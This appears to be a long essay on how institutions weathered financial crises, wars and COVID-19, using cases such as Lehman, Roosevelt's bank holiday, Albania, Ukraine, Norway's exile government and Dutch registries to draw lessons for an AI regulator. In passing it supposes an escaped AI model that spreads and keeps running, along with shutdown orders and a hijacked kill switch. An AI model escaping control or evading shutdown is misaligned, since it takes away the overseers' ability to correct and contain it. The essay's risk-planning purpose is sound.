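Institutions have usually survived financial crises, even when governments fell. American officials ended a nationwide bank run in 1933 and contained another panic in 2008, but they had two advantages that an AI regulator might lack. Their central bank could create the money that people were short of, and banks and markets close at weekends, which gave officials time to act. Iceland and Argentina could not create the money they needed, and they did worse. In Albania, where politicians had backed the fraud that caused the crisis, the police and army collapsed.

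### September and October 2008

By September 2008, heavy losses on American mortgages had made investors unsure which banks could still pay their debts. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with about $600 billion in assets, was running out of cash because other firms no longer wanted to deal with it. *Too Big to Fail* (Baxter, 2010) describes what officials did next. Baxter was the chief lawyer of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the American central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed).

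After markets closed on Friday 12 September, the Treasury, the Fed and Lehman's regulator brought the heads of major financial companies to the New York Fed. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told them there would be no public money for Lehman. They had until Monday to help finance a sale of the bank or prepare for its bankruptcy. By Sunday they had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's hardest-to-sell assets. But the only remaining buyer, the British bank Barclays, could not guarantee Lehman's trades without a shareholder vote. The British authorities would not waive the vote requirement, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday.

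The next day, the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. AIG's executives had come to the New York Fed on the same Friday as the bankers, when the company had only days of cash left, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official investigation.

Baxter says the law explains why the Fed treated AIG and Lehman differently. The Fed could make emergency loans only against good security. AIG could pledge its healthy insurance businesses, while Lehman needed a guarantee far larger than anything it could pledge. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, also said saving Lehman would have been illegal. But the economist Laurence Ball, quoted in Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018), concluded that Lehman had ample collateral for a loan that would have prevented its sudden bankruptcy. Phil Angelides, who chaired the official investigation, thought officials had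 made "a conscious policy decision" not to rescue the bank, according to HousingWire's *Crisis panel chair*.

Baxter and Bernanke were defending their own institution, so their account deserves some caution. By their account, a legal limit stopped a well-staffed institution that wanted to act, whereas Ball argues that it had the power to act and didn't use it. Plans that give a regulator emergency powers could fail in either way.

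The officials' fallback plan did limit the damage. Lehman's American brokerage stayed open with overnight loans from the Fed, and by the end of the week a judge had approved the transfer of its operations to Barclays. Lehman's London brokerage had no such support and went straight into administration. Its staff went home without their pay, and its clients couldn't get out of their trades.

Congress moved more slowly. On 20 September the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and the Dow Jones share index fell 7 per cent that day. The House passed a revised version four days later.

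Meanwhile the Fed kept lending under powers it already had. It also expanded its swap lines because European banks had borrowed heavily in dollars, which European central banks could not create. Through these lines, the Fed gave those central banks dollars in exchange for their own currencies, and they lent the dollars to their banks. By December 2008 the Fed had about $580 billion outstanding in these swaps.

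| What officials did | Where the power came from |
|---|---|
| Took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 7 September | A law that Congress had passed in July |
| Lent to AIG, 16 September | An emergency lending power dating from 1932 |
| Guaranteed money-market funds, 19 September | A fund created in 1934 to stabilise the dollar, which the Treasury put to a new use |
| Lent dollars to foreign central banks | Long-standing powers, used on a much larger scale |
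| Bought shares in banks, from October | The rescue act, which the Treasury had proposed as a way to buy mortgage assets |

Most of these powers existed before Lehman failed, and officials stretched some of them to cover situations nobody had planned for. This is why Chatham House uses 2008 to argue for strengthening institutions before an AI crisis. But officials say the one power they lacked that weekend was the power to guarantee a failing bank's debts, and they didn't get it until almost three weeks after Lehman failed.

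Weekends mattered because creditors could do little while officials negotiated. On a Friday in March 2008, the Fed had lent another investment bank, Bear Stearns, enough to survive until Monday, and by then it had a buyer. Whether officials get that time now depends more on luck. On a Thursday in March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, almost a quarter of its deposits, partly because they could do it so easily online. Regulators closed the bank on Friday and promised on Sunday to protect every depositor. If the run had started on a Monday, they would have had to decide while customers of similar banks were still moving their money.

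### Closing every bank in 1933

Officials can also close banks on weekdays to gain the time a weekend would give them. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, describes how President Franklin Roosevelt shut every American bank for a week in March 1933. The panic had grown after the governor of Michigan closed his state's banks on 14 February to save one in Detroit, which made depositors elsewhere fear that their banks would be next. Cash held by the public rose by about a third in four weeks, from $5.5 billion to $7.3 billion.

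For almost three weeks, the presidency and the Fed were intact, but nobody in Washington took charge as banks closed one state at a time. President Herbert Hoover, who had lost the November election, refused to act without President-elect Roosevelt's public support, and Roosevelt insisted that he had no authority yet, according to Financial History (2023). The Fed also held back. The law required it to hold gold worth 40 per cent of its banknotes, and by 3 March the New York Fed was down to 24 per cent.

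Roosevelt took office on Saturday 4 March 1933 and closed the banks from Monday, relying on a First World War law that had little to do with bank runs. On Thursday Congress approved the closure after the fact and let the Fed issue emergency notes not backed by gold. Roosevelt explained his plan over the radio on Sunday, and the first banks reopened the next morning. By the end of the month, the public had returned two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn during the panic.

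Roosevelt said that only sound banks would reopen, but officials could not have examined thousands of banks in a week. Silber argues that the plan worked because bankers and the press understood the new law as an unofficial guarantee of every deposit in a reopened bank. With a guarantee, depositors did not need to know which banks were sound. The regional Federal Reserve Banks worried about losing money on loans to weak banks. Roosevelt won them over by promising to ask Congress to cover their losses.

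The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore give the bank holiday much less credit, and think share prices recovered because Roosevelt later let the dollar fall. They may be right about the wider recovery, but the timing supports Silber's account of the panic itself. Depositors were already queueing to return their cash on 13 March, and share prices rose 15 per cent on the 15th, when trading resumed. However, more than 4,200 banks were still closed in mid-April.

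Michigan and Roosevelt both closed banks, but with opposite results. Michigan's closure left people in other states free to withdraw their money, and it did not end doubts about the banks. Roosevelt closed banks across the whole country and used the time to change what would happen when they reopened.

### Iceland and Argentina

Iceland's three main banks failed within a week in October 2008. They had grown far larger than the country's economy and owed much of their debt in foreign currencies. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) puts the direct cost to the government at 37.6 per cent of GDP, compared with 4.5 per cent in the United States. Parliament passed an emergency law that let the financial regulator take over the banks, and the government guaranteed all domestic deposits.

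After Iceland's banks collapsed, protests brought down the government in January 2009, and voters chose a new one in April. The courts, parliament and police kept working throughout. In 2012 a special court convicted Geir Haarde, the former prime minister, of failing to hold cabinet meetings about the growing danger, although it did not punish him.

Argentina came closer to losing its legal order as well. The government had fixed the peso at one US dollar, so when people rushed to exchange pesos for dollars in 2001, the central bank could not supply enough. In December the government imposed withdrawal restrictions that lasted a year. Riots followed, dozens of people died, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December.

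The vice-president had resigned the year before, so power passed to the head of the Senate. Congress then chose Adolfo Rodríguez Saá, who resigned after a week when his own party's governors stopped supporting him. The head of the lower house stood in until Congress chose Eduardo Duhalde on 1 January. Five people had lawfully held presidential power in about two weeks.

Argentina's rules of succession worked well, but they could only give someone the right to decide, and Rodríguez Saá lacked the political support to use it. A plan that names a deputy for every official could fail in the same way. Laeven and Valencia estimate that over four years the crisis cost Argentina output worth 71 per cent of one year's GDP.

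### Albania

In the early 1990s, several Albanian companies began taking deposits at very high interest rates. They were or became pyramid schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones. By November 1996, one was offering to triple investors' money in three months, and farmers were selling their livestock to invest. At their peak, the schemes owed the equivalent of almost half of Albania's GDP, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis, 2000).

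The governor of the central bank had warned the government every month that year. But the chief prosecutor decided that the banking law didn't cover the companies, and the justice ministry refused to say whether it did. Several companies had given money to the ruling party's election campaign. In November, as the first scheme was failing, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament accepted medals marking the largest company's fifth anniversary. The government also set up a committee to investigate the schemes, but the committee never met.

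The remaining schemes collapsed early in 1997, and investors rioted. By mid-February, rebels and criminal gangs had taken over much of the south (Greco 1998, *Delegated Peacekeeping*). People looted hundreds of thousands of weapons from army bases and police stations. On 3 March the government declared a state of emergency but could not enforce it. Jarvis puts the death toll at about 2,000.

Other countries were slow to help, partly because they couldn't tell what was happening. Italy and Greece wanted to act quickly because they feared more refugees, while Germany and Britain doubted that troops would help. On 9 March, foreign diplomats helped persuade the main parties to form a caretaker government, which gave other countries a legitimate authority to deal with. NATO and two other European bodies declined to run a military mission. On 28 March, the Security Council voted 14 to none, with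 China abstaining, to authorise an Italian-led force for three months (United Nations, 1997). This was about six weeks after the government lost the south.

Parts of the Albanian state still functioned. In January 1997 the central bank froze the deposits of two large schemes, and their investors eventually got back about half of their money. The economy shrank by 7 per cent that year and grew by 8 per cent the next. But Albania recovered with help from neighbours whose own institutions were intact, and that help would have been harder to find if the same disaster had also struck Italy and Greece.

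### Evidence from many crises

Five famous cases may not be typical. Laeven and Valencia count 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including a few borderline ones, and governments usually managed to respond. In the median crisis, central bank support peaked at 20 per cent of the banks' deposits and foreign debts. About two-thirds of crises ended in less than five years. Bank holidays and deposit freezes were rare.

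This record looks so good partly because of how the researchers define a crisis. They require serious distress in the banking system and, unless the losses are very large, at least three major government measures, such as nationalising banks or guaranteeing their debts. Their list is therefore more likely to miss crises in which the government was too weak to respond. It also leaves out some successes, including the American rescue of March 2023, because officials stopped the run before it spread. Albania's pyramid crisis isn't on the list, presumably because the schemes were not banks, although it damaged the state more than any of the other four cases here.

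A financial crisis can also weaken institutions after the panic is over. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, studied 827 elections and 103 financial crises in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 and found that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30 per cent, on average, in the five years after a crisis. An increase of that size would take a party from 10 to 13 per cent of the vote. Far-left parties made no comparable gains.

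*The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), by the same researchers, reports that strikes, riots and demonstrations more than doubled after financial crises. Since the Second World War, government majorities have shrunk after crises and parliaments have become more divided. Most of the political effects faded within a decade. Other deep recessions had weaker effects, possibly because voters see financial crises as the result of favouritism and bad policy. If so, an AI disaster that voters blamed on a careless company and a friendly regulator might cause similar anger.

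The study's figures on extreme parties only start in 1919, and the increase between the wars, which owed much to Germany and Italy, is not statistically significant in the main regression. The sample leaves out Iceland, Argentina and Albania and consists mostly of countries whose institutions were already strong. A larger far-right vote also does not mean that institutions failed. In most of these countries, the practical result was probably that governments found it harder to pass laws.

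### How the cases score

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each of the five conditions held in each country.

| Case | Continuity | Information | Capacity | Integrity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | Held | Poor before the crisis, better during it | Strong, with gaps until 3 October | Mostly held | Held |
| United States, 1933 | Nobody took charge until 4 March | Poor: officials couldn't tell which banks were sound | Weak until Congress acted | Mostly held | Held once the closure was national |
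| Iceland, 2008 | Government fell, state continued | Poor: the cabinet did not properly discuss the danger | Limited by foreign debts | Mostly held | Held |
| Argentina, 2001 | Five presidents, all lawful | Adequate | Limited by a shortage of dollars | Mostly held | Broke down during the riots |
| Albania, 1997 | Government fell, police and army dissolved | Warnings came but ministers ignored them | Collapsed | Failed before the crisis | Collapsed |

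Governments fell in three of the five cases, but only Albania lost control of its territory. It was the only country whose leaders had openly sided with the cause of the crisis, which fits the idea that integrity matters most. However, Albania was also the poorest of the five and had been a dictatorship until a few years earlier, so this one case isn't enough to confirm that idea.

### What would an AI regulator print?

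The simplest explanation for the Fed's success is that people wanted dollars and the Fed could create them. The cases of Iceland and Argentina support this, because their central banks could not create the foreign money that people wanted. The swap lines support it too, because the Fed lent dollars in 2008 to Sweden, Norway and Denmark, which could not create them either, but never opened a line for Iceland.

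Creating money could only partly resolve these crises. In 1933 the gold rule limited the Fed's lending until Congress changed the law. In 2008 the Fed could lend to banks that were short of cash, but banks that had lost too much needed new capital, and the Treasury needed Congress to approve the money for it. In Albania, printing money could have repaid investors, but it would have caused inflation and would not have brought back the police.

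A bank run is also an unusual emergency because a believable promise can end it. Most depositors don't want their money today if they are sure they can have it tomorrow. Reassuring the public would not stop an escaped AI model from spreading, and the model would keep running over the weekend. Promises could still help with how people react to an AI crisis, such as a run on banks after an AI-driven cyberattack.

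The Fed could always create more dollars, but an AI regulator would be short of things it couldn't create overnight, such as skilled engineers and computers it could trust. It could keep some in reserve. For example, it could store clean machines so that hospitals could keep working while it shut down their infected ones. But if it had enough machines for 50 hospitals and 500 needed them, it would have to choose which hospitals got them.

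A closer equivalent might be a government promise, made in advance, to pay for any damage caused by obeying a shutdown order, much as Roosevelt promised to seek compensation for the regional Federal Reserve Banks. A cloud company might hesitate to cut off thousands of customers if it expected them to sue. The promise would make companies more willing to comply, provided they received the order and believed the government would still be able to pay.

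### Regulators who didn't see it coming

The institutions that contained the panic in 2008 had also failed to prevent it. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervised Lehman's parent company only under a voluntary programme. From March 2008 the New York Fed had two monitors inside Lehman to protect the Fed's loans, but Baxter stresses that they did not supervise the bank. Bernanke later testified that the Fed did not know about Repo 105, an accounting method that made Lehman's debts look smaller. According to testimony quoted by the research firm Wrightson, Lehman's staff had not told their own board about it either.

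It is harder to show that banks had captured their regulators. The regional Federal Reserve Banks are owned by their member commercial banks, which gives those banks an obvious way to influence them. But Silber thinks this ownership may have made the Reserve Banks too cautious about lending in 1933, whereas a captured regulator might have been too generous. The evidence of capture in Albania is much stronger.

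The Fed was able to help in September 2008 despite knowing little, because a lender with good collateral doesn't need to know everything about how the borrower got into trouble. An AI regulator could rarely act knowing so little. To shut down an escaped model, for example, it would at least need to know which computers the model was using.

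## How have institutions performed in wars?

Wars are harder on institutions than financial crises, because an enemy can attack parliaments, banks and telephone networks. Even so, Ukraine's parliament met on the day Russia invaded in 2022, and Norway's government worked from London for most of the Second World War. The Dutch civil service also kept working under German occupation, but it helped the occupiers find the people they meant to murder. In Iraq in 2003, looters and then the American authorities dismantled much of the state.

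### Ukraine's parliament stays in Kyiv

An article on Verfassungsblog explains that in Ukraine, a presidential decree of martial law lapses unless parliament approves it within two days. If the members had fled on 24 February 2022, martial law would have had no legal basis by the weekend. Almost 300 of the 423 members met about two hours after the invasion began, according to Just Security's *In War, Ukraine's Parliament Asserts Its Democratic Role*.

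When Ukraine's parliament met again on 3 March 2022, Russian troops were barely 20 kilometres away. *Finding grace under pressure* (Whitmore, 2022) describes a 17-minute session in which members voted without debate on measures they had already agreed online. Attendance averaged 88 per cent in the first months of the war.

Ukraine's parliament took a serious risk by meeting in person. It needs 226 votes to pass a law, and if a missile had hit the chamber with 88 per cent of members inside, the 50 or so members elsewhere could not have passed anything. Yet parliament adopted no procedure for meeting online or in the metro, partly because the constitution made this difficult. Whitmore thinks that meeting in the chamber still had great value. There were rumours that Viktor Yanukovych, a former president, was waiting in Minsk for Russia to reinstall him, and a public session in the usual place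 left little doubt about who lawfully governed Ukraine.

The war also weakened the checks on that government. Public question time stopped, and the president banned the largest opposition party, which was pro-Russian, without involving parliament or the courts. Debate has partly recovered. Slides published by the Austrian Parliament show that Ukraine's parliament passed 69 per cent of its laws without discussion in the first 15 months of the war, compared with 31 per cent in a later session.

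Ukraine has not resumed elections because it does not hold them under martial law. In February 2025 parliament confirmed that President Volodymyr Zelensky would stay in office until martial law ended (JURIST's *Ukraine parliament says no elections during wartime under martial law* (2025)). On 26 October 2026 it extended martial law for the 21st time, by 90 days (NEWSru.co.il's *Верховная рада в 21-й раз продлила военное положение в Украине* (2026)). The arrangement is lawful and large majorities in parliament support it, but voters have not been able to replace the government since 2019.

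### Moving the data and keeping the banks open

Until days before the invasion, Ukraine's government kept its data on servers in its own buildings, because the law forbade storing it abroad. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) says that parliament changed the law on 17 February. But Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, says in AFCEA's *Ukraine* that encrypted backups abroad were still illegal on the morning of 23 February, when his team drafted a rule allowing them. A cruise missile hit a data centre on 1 March, 12 days after the first date and six days after the second.

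Officials also put servers in containers on lorries so they could drive them away if Russian troops came close. Some systems depended too heavily on particular machines to be moved to the cloud. Staff switched these systems off, and many stayed off for months. Estonia had prepared much earlier by arranging to keep copies of important state data in Luxembourg.

The central bank was better prepared. On the first day of the invasion it kept the banks open, limited cash withdrawals to 100,000 hryvnias (about $3,400) a day, fixed the exchange rate and offered banks unlimited cash (National Bank of Ukraine's *On Operation of Banking System under Martial Law* (2022)). It acted under wartime rules that its board had adopted in 2019. By 3 March, 29 banks had taken unsecured loans from the central bank, but the loans totalled less than 3 per cent of household deposits (National Bank of Ukraine's *The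 Ukrainian banking system remains stable and liquid* (2022)).

Shaban, deputy governor of the National Bank of Ukraine, credits planning that began in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, for keeping the bank running during the full-scale war (*How National Bank managed to ensure routine operation during Russia's full-scale war*). Every bank had to write a continuity plan, and the payment system had reserve sites. Shaban is praising his own employer, but the 2019 rules support his account. Some of the work was still last-minute. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, started moving to the cloud only after the central bank gave permission on 8 March 2022 (PrivatBank's *Financial safety above everything*).

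### The attack on Viasat

As Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, hackers attacked a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, they got in through a badly configured remote-access system and reached the part used to manage the network. They then sent legitimate management commands that overwrote memory in tens of thousands of modems across Europe, including most of those active in Ukraine. Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacements. An attacker who gained control of an AI kill switch could misuse it in the same way, for example by shutting down hospitals' machines.

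Zhora told reporters in March 2022 that the Viasat hack had caused "a really huge loss in communications", and many people assumed he meant the army's. He later said that satellite links were only the army's backup and that its land lines had kept working (Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*). Critics replied that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, and that he was retreating from his first statement. If his later account is right, the army could still coordinate because its main and backup systems used different technology and the same attack could not disable both.

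### How much Ukraine owed to others

Ukraine had prepared for cyberattacks with foreign help, including over $40 million spent by the American aid agency USAID since 2017 (The Cipher Brief's *Equipping U.S. Partners in Cyberspace is a Must*). But *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense* (Beecroft, 2022) finds that this preparation was not enough. Ukraine's seven cybersecurity agencies faced about 800 attacks by the end of March 2022 and relied on Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft for protection on a scale they could not have managed alone. Microsoft gave $107 million of free services to move the data of 20 ministries and more than 100 other state bodies and companies.

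Beecroft's interviewees took part in the defence and had reason to think well of it, but he also reports other explanations for Russia's limited success. Russian hackers may have prepared poorly, or left networks running to spy on them. The help was also not guaranteed to last. By 2025 it was shrinking (The Record's *Western cyber aid to Ukraine faces strain as Russia's war drags on*), although cyber incidents had risen by 19 per cent between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024 (Aspen Digital's *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine* (2025)).

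I think Ukraine's banks kept working mainly because of preparation, while the state's data survived more because of foreign companies and a few weeks of frantic work. Parliament depended on its members' courage and on the army, which kept the Russians out of Kyiv.

### Norway's government leaves Oslo

Germany invaded Norway on 9 April 1940, and the Norwegian army could not hold Oslo. Shortly before 7.30 that morning, a special train left the capital carrying the royal family, the government and about 100 members of parliament. According to *When dictatorship supplanted democracy*, a history published by the Norwegian parliament (the Storting), the members met in Hamar, fled again that evening as German troops approached, and resumed in a school in Elverum. There they authorised the government to make whatever decisions it thought necessary until parliament could meet again.

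This is an example of pre-delegation, which means giving a person or body authority in advance in case the normal decision-makers cannot act. Parliament did it with only hours to spare and without a formal vote, and people have argued about its legal status since. But the delegation gave the government a claim to speak for Norway during its five years abroad.

That claim was especially valuable at sea. Norway had the world's fourth-largest merchant fleet, and the Germans captured only about 15 per cent of it (Siemianowski, 2012, *The Struggle for the Norwegian Shipping Fleet*). On 10 April, German-controlled radio told captains to sail home or to Italian or Spanish harbours. The BBC warned captains not to trust information from Oslo and promised them protection and payment in British ports. Captains at sea had to decide which orders to believe, much as a night manager at a data centre might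 have to decide whether a shutdown order was real.

Norway's government requisitioned the country's merchant fleet on 22 April 1940, and the income helped it keep functioning in exile. According to a history by the Norwegian Government, it needed the money because it reached Britain in June with only a few civil servants and had to build new ministries almost from nothing.

The Norwegian government in exile also needed British courts to respect its decrees. In *Lorentzen v Lydden*, a London firm that had backed out of chartering a Norwegian ship argued that a Norwegian decree could not transfer a debt located in England. Mr Justice Atkinson ruled for the Norwegians, partly because the two countries were fighting together in "a desperate war for their existence". Later English judges declined to follow the decision, so an exile government should probably not count on a similar ruling from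 a court in a country at peace.

Politicians who had stayed in Norway nearly undid all this. On 17 June 1940, under German pressure, parliament's remaining presiding officers declared the Elverum authorisation invalid. They also asked King Haakon to accept a new administration, and he refused. In the University of Oslo's *Norway in 1940*, the historian Øystein Sørensen explains that France was collapsing and the officers must have thought Germany might well win. They hoped to protect democratic institutions and keep the Norwegian fascist leader, Vidkun Quisling, out of power. Germany abandoned the deal in September and installed its own ministers. If the king had agreed in June, the occupiers would have had a Norwegian government that could plausibly claim to be lawful.

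### The Dutch civil service under occupation

Dutch ministers also escaped to London in May 1940, but they left a working civil service behind. The top official in each ministry went on running it under Arthur Seyss-Inquart, Germany's commissioner in the Netherlands. Dutch instructions from 1937 required officials to stay at work during an occupation for the sake of the population, but to resign if their work came to help the enemy more than it helped the population.

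The rule was sensible, but it left each official to judge when that point had come, and the Germans increased their demands gradually. In October 1940 they made civil servants declare on a form whether they were Jewish, and nearly all filled it in. In November they forced out those who were Jewish. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 did so at their local offices. Jacob Lentz, the head of the population registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge.

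The Germans deported about 107,000 Jews from the Netherlands, with help from Dutch police, and only about 5,000 came back. Roughly three-quarters of the country's Jews died, compared with about 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. The Dutch share was higher partly because German control was unusually tight, and the Netherlands had few places to hide and no border with a neutral country. Accurate registers also made it much easier to find people and harder for them to live under false names.

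Backups made this worse. In March 1943 the Dutch resistance attacked Amsterdam's population registry but destroyed only about 15 per cent of its records. A villa in The Hague held duplicates of the identity card records, which officials could use to detect forgeries. The occupiers controlled these copies, unlike the ones Ukraine made to keep its records out of an invader's reach. British aircraft bombed the villa in April 1944, killing about 60 people, but most of the deportations were over by then.

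Dutch Jews would have been better off if the registration system had collapsed in 1940. This is the strongest evidence that an institution that keeps running but no longer protects the people it serves can be worse than one that collapses. The same officials also distributed food, so the case doesn't show that the whole civil service should have stopped work. But anyone who strengthens a government's records and chains of command should consider who might take them over, for instance in a coup carried out with the help of AI.

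Norway had a government in exile, but officials at home still collaborated in similar ways. The German commissioner announced in April 1940 that Norwegian administrators would cooperate and stay in their posts (*Verordnungsblatt Norwegen nr.1,1940* (1940)). In 1942 Norwegian police arrested Jews for deportation. The Germans deported about 770 people, fewer than 40 of whom survived.

France's parliament permanently gave up its powers. On 10 July 1940, after the country's defeat, members of both houses met in Vichy and voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Philippe Pétain, who wanted to end the republic, write a new constitution. The next day he made himself head of state and sent parliament away. By October his government had passed its own law excluding Jews from public office. Norway's parliament had also handed over sweeping powers in a few sentences, but only until it could meet again, and to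 ministers whom the enemy did not control.

### Iraq loses its ministries and its army

American troops took Baghdad on 9 April 2003, and looters spent the next few weeks stripping government buildings. By the usual count, looters wrecked 17 of the 23 ministries. The troops protected the oil ministry, which suggests they could have protected others.

In May the American administrator, Paul Bremer, went further with two orders. The first removed senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs, along with any party member in the top layers of management. The second dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services, which left hundreds of thousands of armed men without work. Some of them later joined the insurgency.

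Bremer argued that the army had already dissolved itself, because its soldiers had gone home, and that Shia and Kurdish Iraqis would not have accepted its return. The soldiers had gone home, but American officers had been planning to recall some units, and soldiers can come back if someone pays them. Bremer also had reason to worry about the institutions' integrity, since they had served a brutal dictator. But he dismissed people mainly by rank, without asking what each had done, and so lost many who knew how to run a hospital or a power station.

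The food ration system recovered much faster. Most Iraqis depended on monthly rations, which they collected from tens of thousands of local agents, and the UN's World Food Programme helped the trade ministry resume distribution in June. The agents worked from small shops in every neighbourhood, so their network was much harder to loot than a ministry, which looters could empty in a day.

| | Ukraine from 2022 | Norway's government in London | Dutch civil service, 1940–45 | Iraqi state, 2003 |
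|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Held, with no fallback for parliament | Held abroad, but parliament did not meet for five years | Held | Collapsed |
| Information | Mostly held | Poor at first, when ships received conflicting orders | Held, to the occupier's benefit | Collapsed |
| Capacity | Held, with foreign help | Small staff, large fleet | Held | Collapsed |
| Integrity | Held, with weaker checks on the president | Held in London, wavered in Oslo | Failed | Had failed under the dictatorship |
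| Compliance | Held | Held at sea, limited at home | Mostly held | Collapsed |

Without the row on integrity, the Dutch civil service would look like the most successful institution in the table.

### Courts that stayed open

Anthropic's draft AI bill would make the government persuade a court before blocking a model. Courts in Britain and the United States stayed open throughout the Second World War, but in two famous cases they were reluctant to question what the government told them.

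The British case, *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), concerned a wartime regulation that let the home secretary detain people if he had "reasonable cause to believe" they had hostile associations. Robert Liversidge asked what the cause was in his case. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by four to one that the home secretary did not have to show one, as long as he honestly believed he had it. Lord Atkin dissented, accusing his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive", and later judges have sided with him.

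In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had refused to leave an area from which the army was removing everyone of Japanese descent. The army removed about 120,000 people, most of them citizens. A federal court cleared Korematsu in 1983, after researchers found that the government had withheld intelligence contradicting its claims that Japanese Americans were disloyal. The justices had relied on the government, a party to the case, for their information, and judges might have to do the same if a government told them that an AI model was about to cause a catastrophe.

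Two cases can't show how courts usually behave. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho, King and Segal (2005) studied about six decades of US Supreme Court decisions on civil rights and liberties. They matched cases from wartime and other international crises with similar peacetime cases, so that differences in the kinds of case or the justices' politics would not distort the comparison.

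The study found that during wars the Court was substantially less likely to side with people claiming their rights, but only in cases unrelated to the war. An ordinary criminal defendant, for example, had a worse chance than in peacetime. The study found no evidence of an effect in cases about the war itself, but there were far fewer of these, so it could easily have missed an effect.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that in war cases the justices stop weighing rights against security and ask instead whether the president and Congress followed the proper process, for example whether Congress authorised what the president did. If they are right, a judge reviewing an AI shutdown order might examine the statute more closely than the technical evidence, so it would be important for Congress to define the power clearly in advance. But clear wording did not help Liversidge, who was detained under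 a regulation that plainly required "reasonable cause".

### The League of Nations and the Security Council

International bodies have done worst when a powerful member started the war. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, and the League of Nations took 17 months to send a commission, receive its report and adopt it. Japan then left the League and kept Manchuria. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League named Italy the aggressor within days and imposed sanctions within seven weeks. But the sanctions left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. The League had the information it needed in both cases, but its strongest members would not risk a war to enforce its decisions.

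The League of Nations later had trouble with integrity as well. After France fell in 1940, its French secretary-general, Joseph Avenol, dismissed much of the staff and looked for an accommodation with the new order in Europe. He resigned that summer.

The founders of the United Nations gave the Security Council powers that the League had lacked, but they also gave five countries a veto. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine. Two days later the Council referred the matter to the General Assembly, using a procedure from 1950 that no veto can block. On 2 March the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw. The Assembly acted within a week of the invasion, but its demand was not binding, and Russia ignored it.

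The UN General Assembly has occasionally done more. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed action over their attack on Egypt, it created the first armed UN peacekeeping force within days. That worked because the United States was pressing both countries to withdraw and Egypt agreed to let the force in. The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would give vetoes to the United States and China, the countries most likely to build a dangerous system, and has no equivalent of the Assembly.

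Agencies with narrow technical jobs have often kept working during wars. In 1940 the League of Nations' economists moved to Princeton, and the International Labour Organization, which still exists, moved to Montreal. During the war in Ukraine, the UN and Turkey brokered a deal that let ships carry almost 33 million tonnes of grain out of Ukrainian ports. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept inspectors at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022.

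These agencies are still vulnerable. A truck bomb killed 22 people at the UN's Baghdad headquarters in August 2003, and the UN then withdrew most of its foreign staff from Iraq. The grain deal ended after a year, when Russia pulled out. The inspectors at Zaporizhzhia can report that shelling has cut the plant's power supply, but they cannot order anyone to stop firing. Rival governments might let a similar team monitor an escaped AI model, because each would want to know where it had spread, but the team would have to rely on others to switch it off.

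## How have institutions performed in pandemics?

A pandemic leaves parliaments, networks and laws intact, so it should damage institutions less than a war does. Almost every government survived COVID-19, but many acted weeks too late, including the two that experts had ranked as best prepared. Tax offices and vaccine developers did better than planned. A weaker state can come much closer to collapse, as Liberia did during the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

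### The first ten weeks of COVID-19

Under international rules, a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might become an international emergency. Hallett, who chairs Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry, points out that governments have little incentive to report outbreaks, because reporting can reduce trade and stigmatise the country (Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*). AI developers have a similar reason not to report problems.

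| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a public notice by Wuhan's health authorities |
| 3 January 2020 | China gives the WHO its first official information. Police in Wuhan reprimand Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people, and the United States diagnoses its first case |
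| 23 January | Wuhan locks down. The WHO's emergency committee is split over whether to advise declaring an emergency |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, with fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with about 118,000 confirmed cases worldwide |

The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by the WHO's member states, found that doctors in Wuhan were quick to spot the unusual cases but that the formal procedures for raising the alarm were much too slow. According to the review, the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, when the WHO's emergency committee first met. Declaring an emergency that day would have gained about eight days.

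Governments then lost far more time than that. After the declaration, too many of them chose to "wait and see", and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month" (UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*). The WHO could not order governments to act, but they didn't need its permission. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December.

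### A faulty test

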